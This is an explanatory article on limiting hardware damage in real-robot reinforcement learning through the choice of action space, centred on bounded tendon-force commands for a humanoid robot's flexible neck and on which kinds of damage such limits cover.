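# Limiting dangerous actions in real-robot reinforcement learning through the choice of action space

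## How a robot learns on its own hardware, and what an action space is

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a controller by trial and error. A program sends commands to a machine, receives a numerical score for the result of each one, and gradually shifts towards commands that score higher. Many roboticists train the controller in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. Others train it on the robot itself, which avoids any mismatch between simulator and reality but means that errors can damage real gears, cables and bearings. One protection is to choose in advance which quantities the program can command, and over what range, so that no command it sends can cause a particular kind of damage.

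Learning on hardware is rare but workable. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Raffin, 2025) describes a small racing car that learned basic driving in five to ten minutes and a four-legged robot that took about four hours to learn a basic walk. Raffin did the work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) as a doctoral thesis, which the Technical University of Munich accepted in May 2025. He puts wear from exploration first among the difficulties. At 30 commands a second, a two-hour session contains 216,000 commands, too many for a person to check each one before it reaches a motor.

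### The learning loop

A simple example is a motorized elbow joint that must bring the forearm to a given angle and keep it there. The terms used here come from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. The state is the information available at one moment, in this case the joint's angle, its speed and the target angle. The action is the command, and the policy is the learned rule that turns a state into an action, nowadays usually a neural network. One time step later, the robot receives a new state and a reward, such as minus the number of degrees between the forearm and the target. This cycle repeats, perhaps 25 times a second. An episode is one attempt, for instance five seconds long, after which the arm returns to its starting pose.

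The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time, not just the next reward. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ slightly below 1. This sum leaves out damage to the robot, such as a fraying cable, unless the designer includes a penalty for it in the reward. Without such a penalty, slamming the forearm across scores better than moving it gently if slamming reaches the target a tenth of a second sooner.

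Sutton and Barto treat anything the program cannot change at will as part of the world, not the learner. A robot's motors and linkages therefore belong to the world, even though they are inside the robot. The designer has some freedom in placing this boundary. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they give the example of a car driver, whose actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. Each definition gives the learner a different kind of control over the machine.

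### Exploration noise

A program that always sent its current best command would never discover a better one. Algorithms for continuous commands therefore add exploration noise: a = μ(s) + ε, where μ(s) is the policy's preferred command in state s and ε is a random number from a bell curve. Usually the program draws ε independently at every step, which is called unstructured noise or white noise. At the start of training, the commands are often completely random. *Fade to...Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026), a simulation study of a robot arm and a robot hand, began every run with 1,000 steps of uniformly random actions. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) did much the same on a real four-legged robot for about four minutes.

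Suppose the elbow's command is a target angle between −45° and +45°, which the program draws uniformly at random 25 times a second. Two independent draws from a range differ on average by a third of its width, so every 40 milliseconds the target jumps by an average of 30° in either direction. An engineer moving the same joint would send a ramp of small steps. The arm cannot follow the random jumps, so the motor receives repeated reversals and much of the noise cancels out before the forearm has moved far. Raffin criticizes unstructured noise for both effects, because it wears the hardware and explores poorly.

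Reducing the noise would not solve the problem, because the policy itself can choose bad commands. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm family that Raffin uses on hardware, also trains networks to estimate how much reward a command will bring in the long run, and pushes the policy towards commands with high estimates. For commands that the robot has hardly tried, the estimate is little better than a guess. Raffin describes how, in an older relative of SAC, the policy drifts towards commands whose estimates are too high. The robot may then execute an extreme command even without noise. SAC keeps two estimates and uses the lower one, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it. A limit on the action space applies whether a bad command comes from the noise or from the policy.

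### What the policy commands

The policy seldom sets the current in a motor. Its command goes to a low-level controller, a conventional control loop that runs much faster and works out the motor effort needed. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019), the policy issues an action 20 times a second and the controller computes joint torques 500 times a second, so one action governs 25 rounds of control. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, give the usual formulas. For a position command the torque is

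τ = K(q′ − q) − Dv

where q′ is the requested angle, q the measured angle, v the joint's speed, and K and D are constants that the engineer tunes. The joint behaves as if a spring joined it to its target, with a damper to stop it swinging. For a velocity command the torque is τ = D(v′ − v), which pushes harder the further the joint's speed falls short of the requested speed v′. With a position command the torque grows with the distance still to go, so a limit on the target angle does not settle how hard the motor will pull.

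The designer chooses what the policy's command specifies. It can be an absolute joint angle, a change in joint angle, a speed, or the position of the robot's hand, which software converts into joint angles. It can also be the motor torque, with very little between the policy and the motor. On a cable-driven robot, the command can be the tension in each cable, and on a soft robot driven by compressed air, it can be the pressure in each chamber.

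A change of angle can be added to either the robot's measured position or the previous target, a distinction made in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023). The choice matters when something blocks the joint. If each change is added to the previous target, a series of small steps can move the target far from the stuck joint, and the imaginary spring tightens as the gap grows.

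The action space is the set of commands the policy can issue. It defines which variables the policy controls, the range of each, and how often it sends commands. Software sets the range mostly by scaling. SAC passes its output, including noise, through a function that squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1, and then multiplies the result by a constant to convert it into physical units. The command therefore stays within the range however large the noise or the policy's error. Azimi and colleagues also bounded their actions to that interval. For a task of picking up a block, they multiplied the joint-velocity action by 1.0 in simulation and by 0.20 on the real arm, so the policy could command at most a fifth of the speed it could in simulation.

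Such a range limits the commands a policy can send, but other software may change those commands before the robot moves. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) discusses the UR5, a widely used commercial arm whose built-in controller modifies position and velocity commands. Velocity commands worked directly on this arm, but position commands had to be smoothed first. To guarantee anything about forces or speeds, a designer has to know what the intermediate software does with a command as well as what the policy is allowed to send.

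Researchers have mostly compared action spaces by how well a robot learns with them. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) found that none of torque, velocity and position was best across its simulated tasks. Protecting the robot was also a motive in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020), a study of walking robots built from actuator modules. The designers chose position commands with a deliberately weak controller, mainly because they could then enforce limits on the joint angles. Raffin recommends switching from positions to forces for a robotic neck. These choices don't conflict, because an angle limit keeps a joint from bending too far, while a force limit keeps a motor from pulling too hard on a cable.

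### Tendon-driven robots and the claim about them

In a tendon-driven robot, the motors move the body through cables, much as a hand lever works a bicycle brake. A cable can only pull, so each movement needs an opposing force from either another cable or the springiness of the body. The neck of David, a humanoid robot at DLR, uses both. A flexible column joins a fixed lower plate to a movable upper plate, and cables run from the upper plate down to motors in the base. Pulling harder on one side bends the column toward that side.

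The tendon force is the tension in such a cable, measured in newtons (N). Too much force strains the cable and its fittings. Too little lets the cable go slack, so its length no longer indicates the head's pose. Raffin notes that rapid motion or external contact can cause slack. A motor-position command sets how much cable the motor winds in, so the tension depends on the neck's posture and on anything holding the head. A tendon-force command sets the tension and lets the amount of cable wound in vary.

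Raffin's claim depends on that exchange. Section 2.4.4 of the thesis, which concerns safety, recommends careful design of the action space "to limit dangerous actions" and gives the example of a robotic neck, where controlling bounded tendon forces instead of motor positions "can prevent tendon damage". The example had already appeared in the slides for Raffin's February 2024 talk, *Designing and Running Real-World Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, as one of four ways to avoid breaking a robot. The slide omits the word "bounded", which is important because a force command without an upper limit could snap a tendon as easily as a position command could.

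The wording concerns only tendons, so it doesn't cover a head that strikes a shelf or a motor that overheats. "Can prevent" is also weaker than "rules out", and Raffin gives no derivation or figures at that point in the thesis. Elsewhere in the thesis, Raffin reports that noisy commands damaged the neck's tendons in a trial whose setup included force limits. A bound on tension may well prevent one kind of tendon damage but not others.

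Raffin lists the choice of action space alongside several other protections. A safety layer is a separate program that checks each command and overrides any that break a constraint, for instance to keep an arm from knocking things over. Prior knowledge, such as a controller that already does part of the job, leaves less for the robot to learn by trial and error. Smoother exploration replaces unstructured noise with noise that varies gradually. In Raffin's method, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), the noise is a function of the state, and the program redraws that function only once every n steps. A designer can also put a penalty in the reward. Sutton and Barto suggest a small negative reward for jerky motion in a pick-and-place arm, and Raffin used a similar penalty on the neck. But the robot receives a penalty one step after the action, so it has to do the harmful thing, probably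 many times, before the policy moves away from it, whereas a limited action space removes the harmful command before the robot can try it.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Mechanical reasoning can establish that no allowed command requests more than a given tension. With further assumptions, such as a working force sensor and a controller that holds its target, it can also establish that the cable never carries more than that tension. Finding out how many reversals a cable survives requires hardware tests. The test closest to the claim is Raffin's own on the neck, which involved real tendons and real damage. However, it covered only one robot, and it used force commands throughout, so it offers no comparison with motor position commands.

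Simulation makes it easier to compare many conditions. López and Cruz carried out 6,000 training runs, thirty for each of 200 pairings of a task with a type of noise, and measured how jerky the commands were. Their simulated arm doesn't wear out, so jerkiness has to serve as a proxy for wear. Studies of physical robots can observe wear directly, but they usually don't include such comparisons. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) ran weeks of non-stop learning on a robot that operates a game controller, without a mechanical failure. They had also designed the robot so that all movement goes through bearings, so it's unclear how much of its durability came from the bearings and how much from the commands. For limits that change with the robot's position and speed, a proof can cover every allowed command, but it holds only as far as its equations describe the machine.

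## What a force limit guarantees: the mechanical argument

An action space is safe by construction against one kind of damage if, under stated assumptions, no sequence of commands it allows can cause that damage. To check such a claim, a designer needs to know which physical quantity causes the harm and the value at which harm begins. For a snapping cable, these are the tension and the cable's breaking load. The guarantee is that the tension stays below the breaking load for every policy, in every state the robot can reach, and under every disturbance the designer has allowed for.

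"Every policy" includes a new network that outputs random numbers, a fully trained one, and one that a software bug has stuck at maximum output, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the robot has learned. A thousand harmless attempts by one trained policy would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the next training update changes the policy. The guarantee also needs to list the disturbances it covers, because no limit holds under every disturbance. A designer might allow for a person holding the robot's head still but not for a falling toolbox.

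Many controllers aim for something weaker. *Model Predictive Control for a Tendon-Driven Surgical Robot with Safety Constraints*, by Cursi, Modugno and Kormushev, describes a controller that sends motor positions to a surgical instrument and uses an optimizer to keep the motor torques within limits. A neural network predicts the torques from the motors' positions and speeds. Because the optimizer could not always find a movement that met every limit, it was allowed to exceed the torque limit at a penalty. In one simulated run with a limit of 0.5 millinewton-metres, the torque peaked at 0.538, nearly 8% too high. The limits on motor position, speed and acceleration held in every simulated run. Those limits were hard, and they were easier to enforce because the optimizer set these quantities directly but could only estimate the torque.

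### Commanding length and commanding force

If the body of a tendon-driven robot doesn't follow a motor-position command, the cable stretches and the control loop pulls harder. The tension is roughly

T = k × e

where e is the difference between the cable's actual length and the requested length, and k is the combined stiffness of the cable and the control loop. With an illustrative stiffness of 50 N/mm, an error of 2 mm produces 100 N. Someone holding the robot's head could cause an error of that size without any change in the command.

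Opposing cables can also load each other. Suppose two such cables pull on opposite sides of a joint, and a software error makes their combined target length 4 mm too short. Each motor stops 2 mm short of its target, with 100 N of tension in its cable. The pulls cancel, so the joint stays where it should be and its angle sensor does not detect the problem.

*Antagonist Inhibition Control in Redundant Tendon-driven Structures Based on Human Reciprocal Innervation* (Kawaharazuka, Kawamura and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reduce excess cable tension in Kengoro, a University of Tokyo humanoid with 116 motor-driven cables for muscles. A geometric model cannot fully reproduce how the cables wrap around the body, so some of the requested cable lengths are wrong. Opposing cables then pull against each other, and the researchers warn of fatal damage to the robot's muscles or bones. Their usual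 controller set each tension to a small constant plus stiffness times length error. The new controller kept only the constant part, about 20 N, for any cable opposing the intended movement. In a shoulder movement, this lowered the highest tension from about 420 N to 275 N. When Kengoro raised its arm fully, the usual controller drove one cable past the roughly 540 N that its sensor could measure, while tension under the new controller peaked at about 440 N.

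These results support removing length targets from cables that don't need them. They don't test a tension cap, because the working cables still followed length targets and the formula set no upper limit on tension.

A softer controller would also reduce the tension. At 5 N/mm, the 2 mm error would produce only 10 N, but the robot would resist a load less firmly. *Online Self-body Image Acquisition Considering Changes in Muscle Routes* (2024), on similar humanoids, describes another drawback of low stiffness, that the cables settle at lengths that differ from the requested ones. A position command does imply a maximum tension, equal to the stiffness times the largest possible length error. If that error is 30 mm, the maximum is 150 N for the soft controller and 1,500 N for the stiff one, which may be far more than the cable can take.

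With a tension command, the policy chooses a value between a lower and an upper limit, and the low-level controller winds cable in or out until the measured tension matches. If someone holds the head, the neck stops moving and the tension stays at the commanded value. If someone pushes the head against a cable's pull, the motor lets cable out. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) sets the limits at 10 N and 40 N for the neck of the robot David. The limits have to apply to the total tension. If the policy commands changes in tension and the software only limits each change to 5 N, twenty increases in a row can add 100 N.

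A position-controlled motor can have a tension cap too. The robot in *Model-less Active Compliance for Continuum Robots using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), by Jakes, Ge and Wu, used hobby-type servo motors with a holding torque of 13 kg·cm on a wheel of 20 mm radius. Dividing torque by radius gives about 64 N, close to the 65 N that they state as the maximum safe force. The motors took position commands but were too weak to pull much harder than that. A position command with a dependable torque limit can therefore protect the tendon as well as a tension command can. However, many position commands will require more force than the motor can deliver, and these will all have the same result. With a tension command, the policy chooses directly among the tensions the designer permits.

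Tension control also has practical drawbacks. Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2025) chose length commands for the humanoid Musashi because friction in the muscles makes tension control difficult (*Reflex-based Motion Strategy of Musculoskeletal Humanoids under Environmental Contact*). In the Kengoro study, a controller based on joint torque avoided high opposing tensions, but it made the cables prone to vibration and raised the shoulder by only 60° when the command was 120°. Switching to force commands may give a clear limit on tension but reduce position accuracy.

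A limit on motor position may not even limit the position of the joint. The small four-legged robot bert, which Raffin also used in his thesis, has very soft springs between its motors and joints. When it stands with its joints at 30°, an outside push can drive the joints into their end stops while the motors stay still.

### Why a tendon also needs a minimum tension

The lower limit prevents slack. Jakes and colleagues note that slack makes sensor readings invalid and may damage the structure. A cable can pull but not push, so it cannot apply a negative force even if the controller calculates one. In *Toward Dynamic Control of Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots using Clarke Transform*, Muhmann, Grassmann and colleagues (2025) developed ways to prevent negative forces and tested their controllers on a flexible prototype with five tendons.

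Slack can also lead to excessive tension. Imagine that a 1 kg head moves freely at 0.5 m/s until a slack cable with a stiffness of 50 N/mm pulls tight and stops it. The cable has to absorb the head's energy of motion, so the peak tension is

T = v√(km) = 0.5 × √(50,000 × 1) ≈ 112 N

with k in newtons per metre. The peak arrives about 7 milliseconds after the cable tightens. A fast motor could let out enough cable to soften the jolt, but a slow one could not, even if the policy had never requested more than 40 N. An upper limit on tension therefore depends partly on the lower one. The lower limit is itself only a target, since the head may move faster than the motor can take up cable.

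Keeping every cable within both limits while still producing the required movement is a calculation in its own right, often called tension management. Abdallah and Wampler (2011), in *Torque control of underactuated tendon-driven fingers*, use the relation

τ = R f

where f lists the cable tensions, τ lists the resulting torques at the joints, and the matrix R contains the distances at which the cables act. Limits on f therefore restrict the torques available. If the layout of the cables makes R nearly singular, meaning that the cables have very little leverage in some direction, even a moderate torque in that direction needs a large tension.

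The simplest case is a joint with two opposing cables, each acting 10 mm from the axis. If their tensions are f₁ and f₂, the torque is 0.01 × (f₁ − f₂). A torque of 0.2 newton-metres requires a difference of 20 N, which could come from tensions of 30 N and 10 N or 40 N and 20 N. The lower pair puts less load on the cables, while the higher pair can make the joint stiffer if the cables are springy. If each tension must stay between 10 N and 40 N, the joint can produce at most 0.3 newton-metres. The lower limit prevents slack but reduces the maximum torque by a quarter, from 0.4 newton-metres.

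The same calculation applies to hands, but with more joints. *Decoupled Control of Position and / or Force of Tendon Driven Fingers* (Lange, Quere and Raffin, 2019) describes the hand of the robot David, in which six or eight tendons drive the four joints of each finger. Full control of four joints requires at least five tendons, so with six or eight there is some choice in how to share the load among them.

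The patent *Joint-space impedance control for tendon-driven manipulators* combines tension limits with torque control. Its controller converts the torque error into tensions, applies the minimum and maximum there, and converts the result back into joint torques. An RL policy could therefore command joint torques while the low-level controller limits the tensions. Abdallah, Platt and colleagues (2010) report in *Applied Joint-Space Torque and Stiffness Control of Tendon-Driven Fingers* that when each tendon is controlled separately, a response on one temporarily disturbs the others because the tendons share joints. Their joint-torque controller avoided this and responded faster.

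Some fingers have too few tendons to hold every joint in position. Abdallah and Wampler found that such a finger can move loosely within a region where its tendons are slack. Tension control removes the slack, and the minimum tension protects the cable. But the minimum tension does not determine the finger's posture, so the finger closes until it reaches its joint limits or wraps around an object.

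Other cable robots, such as a camera platform hanging from several winches, need a minimum tension for the same reason. In a flexible neck or arm, the cables also compress the column that they bend. Four cables at 40 N each can press on it with up to 160 N, although no cable exceeds its own limit. The controller in *Model-Less Feedback Control of Space-based Continuum Manipulators using Backbone Tension Optimization* (2025) keeps every cable above a minimum tension and otherwise keeps opposing pulls small, so that the column doesn't buckle. A limit on each cable is still enough to rule out buckling if the column can withstand all the cables pulling at their maximum together, in any posture it can reach.

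In *Learning-Based Dynamics Modeling and Robust Control for Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) protect the column with velocity commands. They warn that random exploration early in RL often damages such robots irreversibly, and they trained their policy on recorded data instead. Three motors bend each section. Software subtracts the average of the three commands from each one so the motors don't all wind in together. It then cuts any command that exceeds the speed limit.

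The order of those two steps matters. With raw commands of 9, 0 and 0 mm/s and a speed limit of 3 mm/s, subtracting the average gives 6, −3 and −3, which add up to zero. Applying the speed limit then changes them to 3, −3 and −3, which do not. With the published formula, a large enough command can therefore break the rule meant to protect the column. Scaling all three commands down by the same factor would keep the sum at zero, but a speed limit still would not cap the tension, because a slow motor can pull hard on a blocked cable.

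### What can go wrong below the limit

Even if the controller keeps the tension at its sensor below the limit, the robot can be damaged in other ways. The calculations below use illustrative round numbers that don't come from any particular robot.

Friction makes the tension differ along the cable. Where a cable slides around a fixed guide, the tension on the side it moves towards can be exp(μθ) times the tension on the other side, where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle through which the cable turns, in radians. For μ = 0.15 and a quarter turn, the factor is 1.27, so 40 N on one side means about 51 N on the other. A second such bend raises this to about 64 N. If the sensor is near the motor and something forces the head to pull cable out, the higher tension is on the head's side, where the sensor cannot detect it. A designer can allow for this by lowering the limit, provided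 the friction doesn't increase as the parts wear.

A limit on force doesn't limit speed. Suppose a net force of 30 N acts on a free 1 kg link over a distance of 0.1 m. It does 3 joules of work, and the link reaches

v = √(2Fd/m) = √(2 × 30 × 0.1 / 1) ≈ 2.4 m/s

If the link then hits a stop that gives by 1 mm, the average stopping force is 3,000 N, a hundred times the force that set it moving. The impact could crack the stop, the link or whatever is in the way. In a real neck, friction and the springy column would slow the movement, but the tension limit would not. Springs can also add speed, as on bert, where the energy stored in a spring turns into joint speed when the leg releases it at the right moment.

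An elastic structure can also bend much further under an alternating force than under a steady force of the same size. If the force alternates at the structure's natural frequency, each push adds to the movement, as on a playground swing. The movement grows to about 1/(2ζ) times what the steady force would cause, where the damping ratio ζ measures how quickly vibrations die away. With ζ = 0.1, if a steady 15 N bends the column by 10 mm, a 15 N force alternating at the natural frequency bends it by about 50 mm, and the movement passes 40 mm within three cycles. Unstructured noise is unlikely to sustain this for long because its energy is spread over many frequencies, but a policy could learn to do so if swinging earned more reward. Raffin wanted bert to use its natural rhythm in this way because its motors are weak. On a robot whose column can crack, the same behaviour would be a hazard even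 within the force limits.

How much a motor heats up depends on how long it pulls as well as how hard. The heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so holding 40 N produces roughly four times as much heat as holding 20 N. Kawaharazuka and colleagues tested this on Musashi with a 3.6 kg dumbbell. With ordinary length control, the motor temperature rose quickly, and they stopped the run when it passed 80 °C. They then added a controller that relaxed unneeded muscles in steps of 0.03 mm, as long as the posture barely changed, and the temperature stayed below 60 °C.

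A tension limit can prevent overheating if the motor can hold that tension indefinitely. In the Kengoro study, the motors began to heat up above about 30 kilograms-force (kgf), or 290 N. A limit near 55 kgf, the most the tension sensors could measure, would allow overheating. A limit below 30 kgf might prevent it, but would also rule out some of Kengoro's heavier movements, since raising the arm took 45 kgf even with the improved controller.

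A limit on peak tension doesn't limit how often the tension changes. If a policy alternates between 10 N and 40 N at 30 commands a second, the cable goes through 15 load cycles every second, or 108,000 in two hours. Metal and fibre can fail after enough cycles at a load they would easily survive once. With a rate limit of 5 N per step, a swing from 10 N to 40 N and back takes 12 steps, which reduces the two-hour count to 18,000. The policy could still make 15 cycles a second if each swing were only 5 N.

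How much those small reversals matter depends on whether the cable is damaged by fatigue or by rubbing. Engineers often assume that fatigue life falls steeply as load cycles get larger. If it varies with the inverse fifth power of the load, a cable would survive 7,776 times as many 5 N cycles as 30 N cycles. Wear from rubbing is more nearly proportional to the contact pressure times the distance slid, so many small movements can do as much harm as a few large ones. A rate limit therefore protects a cable better against fatigue than against rubbing on a bearing, which was the problem on David's neck.

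### Where the limit is enforced

A limit in the learning code is the easiest kind to set but also the easiest to bypass. It applies to every output of the policy but doesn't cover a reset routine that moves the robot between attempts, a technician's test script or a mistake in converting units. If the learning program crashes, a low-level controller that was given a tension command can keep holding the last tension, which is within the limits, but a motor that was given a velocity command may keep winding until something stops it or a timer cuts the power.

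The low-level controller applies the limit much more often. On David's neck, the motor-current loop ran 3,000 times a second, or 100 times for each command from the policy. If this controller also checks the limits, they apply to commands from any program. But the controller still depends on its sensor. If the sensor reads 10% low, the controller holds about 44 N instead of 40 N. A broken sensor that always reads zero is worse, because the controller keeps winding in cable to reach a tension it never detects. Kengoro's sensors failed less severely. Their readings levelled off at 55 kilograms-force when the researchers estimated the real tension at 60 to 70.

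Sensors also smooth out short peaks. Jakes and colleagues' robot averaged its tension readings over roughly 13 milliseconds and passed them to the control loop 100 times a second. A 7-millisecond rise like the one in the slack-cable example would appear smaller than it was, and too late for the motor to respond. Jakes and colleagues also found that the tension overshot when the cable's speed changed suddenly, particularly at 10 mm/s, the fastest of the three speeds they show. That is slow for a robot, so RL with rapidly changing commands could well produce larger overshoots.

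Some robots have no tension sensor or lose the signal from it. *Position Control of Tendon-Driven Fingers with Position Controlled Actuators* (Abdallah, Platt and colleagues, 2012) treats position control as the alternative when there is no tension feedback or torque control. Abdallah, Diftler and colleagues (2013) patented a finger that uses force control when a tension sensor is available and position-based control otherwise. Switching to position control keeps the hand working but may remove the tension cap, so a learning experiment that relies on the cap should stop when the switch happens.

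A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a motor driver can approximately limit torque by limiting current, without a tension sensor. *Tendon Force Modeling for Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuryev and Hughes, 2026) attributes the error in this approximation to friction in the motor and irregularities in its gearbox. Yuryev and Hughes measured tendon forces with a separate force sensor and trained a neural network to predict them from the motor's position, speed and target. The network needed the last 1.5 seconds of data, partly because friction depends on the direction in which the motor has been moving. Its predictions came within 3% of the motor's maximum force. That is accurate enough to be useful in simulation, but a prediction that is usually right can't guarantee that the tension stays below a limit.

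A current limit also does not account for the motor's own momentum. A rotor with an inertia of 10 g·cm², geared down 100 to 1 onto a spool of 10 mm radius, resists changes in cable speed like a 100 kg mass. If it is winding in cable at 50 mm/s and the cable jams, the formula for the slack cable again gives a peak of about 112 N at a stiffness of 50 N/mm. Cutting the current to zero would not prevent this peak, which arrives about 70 milliseconds after the jam. To prevent it, the driver would have to brake the rotor within a few tens of milliseconds.

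A slip clutch is a mechanical coupling that slips when the torque through it exceeds a set value. If it sits between the gearbox and the spool, it limits the pull even when the software, the sensor and the current limit have all failed, and it isolates the cable from most of the rotor's momentum. But its setting can drift with wear, dirt and temperature, and the spool's inertia still acts on the cable. After the clutch slips, the motor's angle no longer indicates how much cable is out, so the robot needs recalibrating.

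A designer can combine these protections by setting them at increasing forces. For a cable that breaks at 200 N, for example, the policy's limit could be 40 N, the motor current limit equivalent to 60 N and the clutch setting 90 N. The policy would never reach the current limit in normal use, and the clutch would slip only after something else had failed. The gaps leave room for friction and measurement error, and the clutch slips before the cable breaks.

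### Inherently safe design in machinery standards

Machinery engineers have a similar idea called inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard or reducing its risk by changing the machine itself, for instance by choosing a motor too weak to crush a hand. A Japanese Standards Association (JSA) guide to the 2003 edition of ISO 12100, the general machinery standard, ranks inherently safe design first, guards and other protective devices second, and instructions and warnings third. This is because a feature of the machine tends to keep working, whereas a guard can fail and people can remove it or ignore a warning. The draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps inherently safe design among its principles.

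Limiting a policy's tension commands follows the same reasoning, but a software limit is less permanent than a weak motor because anyone who edits the code can raise it. The standard covers both. The contents list of *MS ISO 12100:2012* (Standards Malaysia, 2012), the Malaysian adoption, includes a clause on applying inherently safe design to control systems, followed by one on minimizing the probability that safety functions fail. A designer who relies on a software limit therefore has to consider how often the software, sensor and wiring might fail, as well as whether the limit is set correctly.

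ISO 12100 also has a different purpose. It doesn't deal with damage to property (ISO, 2010), and a robot's tendons are property. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also concerns people's safety. Its 2025 edition is more explicit than the previous one about how reliable safety-related control functions must be. A robot would not meet either standard merely because its tendons cannot snap. A 40 N limit that protects a tendon could still let the robot's head hit someone at more than 2 m/s.

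### Which kinds of damage a tension limit covers

The table below assumes fixed lower and upper limits on each cable's tension, a working sensor, and a low-level controller that holds its target. "Partly covered" means that the limit reduces the risk, or rules out the damage only under a further condition.

| Kind of damage | Coverage | Reason or further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cable snaps because the motor pulls too hard | Covered | The limit must leave a margin for friction along the cable and sensor error |
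| Opposing cables overload each other | Covered | Each cable stays below its own limit, even if the robot's geometric model is wrong |
| Column buckles under the combined pull | Partly covered | The column must withstand all cables at maximum together, in every posture |
| Cable goes slack | Partly covered | The lower limit helps, but the body can move faster than the motor takes up cable |
| Cable snaps when a jam or a slack cable causes a jolt | Partly covered | The motor must brake or let out cable before the tension peaks, or a clutch must slip |
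| Motor overheats | Partly covered | The upper limit must be a tension the motor can hold indefinitely |
| Cable fails after repeated loading | Partly covered | A smaller tension range extends its life, but the number of cycles has no limit |
| Cable wears through by rubbing on a bearing | Not covered | Many small movements can cause wear at any permitted tension |
| Link hits its end stop or a nearby object | Not covered | A limited force can still build up a high speed |
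| Elastic column bends too far at its natural frequency | Not covered | Repeated pushes within the limits add up |

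## The experiment on a tendon-driven robotic neck

Raffin's example of bounded tendon forces comes from an experiment on the neck of the humanoid robot David, which he cites directly after the example in his keynote slides. The tendons were damaged despite the force limits, so the experiment is more relevant to what such limits fail to prevent than to what they do prevent.

### The neck and why it is hard to model

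DLR's *Structurally Flexible Humanoid Spine based on a Tendon-Driven Elastic Continuum* describes a robot with a silicone column, moved by tendons, in place of a jointed spine. The designers wanted the robot to survive knocks in unknown surroundings while keeping roughly human strength, size and range of movement. In the neck, four tendons run alongside the column without touching it. The same mechanism could serve as a torso.

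The head's pose has six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation, and four tendons cannot set all six independently. Raffin, Kober and Stulp therefore gave the policy four targets, the three angles and one position coordinate, and left the other two position coordinates to follow from how the column bends.

The neck has no joints, so its pose cannot be calculated from joint angles and link lengths, as an ordinary robot arm's can. The column can bend, twist and compress anywhere along its length, and a pull on one tendon changes the geometry for the other three. Even computing the column's shape at rest is a research problem, for which Deutschmann, Eugster and Ott (2018) developed and compared two methods in *Reduced Models for the Static Simulation of an Elastic Continuum Mechanism*. To account for movement, Deutschmann (2020), in *Modeling and Control for a Class of Tendon-Driven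 Continuum Mechanisms*, represented the mechanism as rigid bodies pulled by tendons. He combined this model with real-time estimates of pose and velocity, which made model-based control possible while the robot moves. Raffin and colleagues object that such models take a lot of computing and depend on assumptions that the physical neck may not meet. Learning on the hardware avoids the need for such models.

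The robot cannot measure the shape of its column directly either. It has eight length readings, four from the tendons and four from additional sensors. Raffin used only 20 poses, measured with an external tracking system, to fit simple formulas that turn these readings into a pose. The best formula, a second-order polynomial, had a mean error of 0.2 mm and 0.1°, compared with 1.1 mm and 0.9° for an estimator based on a physical model. In the learning experiment, the policy got the head's pose from this kind of estimate.

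Raffin guarded against false readings from slack tendons by fitting several formulas to different subsets of the sensors. When he simulated a slack tendon by setting its reading to zero, the formulas' estimates differed sharply, and the program switched to the formulas that didn't use the faulty sensor. The estimate remained accurate with four of the eight sensors not working. The minimum force of 10 N also makes slack less likely.

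### The task and the training set-up

In each trial, the policy had up to five seconds to bring the head to a target pose. A trial succeeded if the head came within 10 mm of the target position and 5° of the target orientation. The policy received 16 numbers: four tendon lengths, four tendon forces, the four coordinates of the current pose and the four of the target.

The paper's appendix adds the previous set of readings and the last action to this list, which would bring the total to 36. Communication between the computer and the robot takes time, so a command may still be on its way when the next readings arrive. Without the extra inputs, the policy could receive the same readings in two situations that then develop differently.

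The reward decreased with distance from the target position and angle from the target orientation, weighted so that the two counted about equally. Raffin and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty for abrupt changes, to reduce oscillation in the trained policy. They updated the networks only after each trial, on a four-core laptop, so any sudden change of command during a trial came from the noise or from the policy's response to new readings.

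An earlier draft of the paper used stricter thresholds of 2 mm and 1°. The robot earned a bonus for reaching the target and staying there for half a second, and the draft reports that the policy reached 98% of its targets after one hour of training. The later version relaxed the thresholds to 10 mm and 5°, and its text omits the 98% figure. Raffin and colleagues don't explain the change, so the earlier success rate calls for some caution.

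### What the action limits allow

Thirty times a second, the policy commanded a change of at most 5 N, up or down, in each of the four tendon forces. Software kept the resulting forces between 10 N and 40 N, and a controller adjusted the motor currents 3,000 times a second to produce them. The action space combined fixed limits on force with a limit on how fast it could change.

The permitted range is 30 N wide, so a tendon's target can cross it in six steps, or 0.2 seconds. This rate of 150 N per second is fast enough for the policy to move the head quickly. The appendix gives a maximum of 200 steps for a five-second trial, which implies 40 commands per second instead of 30. At that rate, crossing the range would take 0.15 seconds.

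The rate limit makes random commands much gentler. If a policy chose the target force directly, at random between 10 N and 40 N, successive targets would differ by 10 N on average and by as much as 30 N. If it instead chooses a random change between −5 N and +5 N, the average step is 2.5 N and the largest is 5 N. These changes add up to a random walk. Ignoring the outer limits, the target would typically drift about 16 N in one second, so the force on the tendon would still cover most of its range before long.

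But the rate limit doesn't make reversals rarer, and the policy can reverse the direction of a tendon's target at every step. With random changes, the direction reverses at about half of all steps, or 15 times a second in each tendon. To reduce reversals, a designer would have to send commands less often or smooth them. At five commands a second, for example, a tendon's target could change direction at most five times a second, but the policy would also correct errors more slowly.

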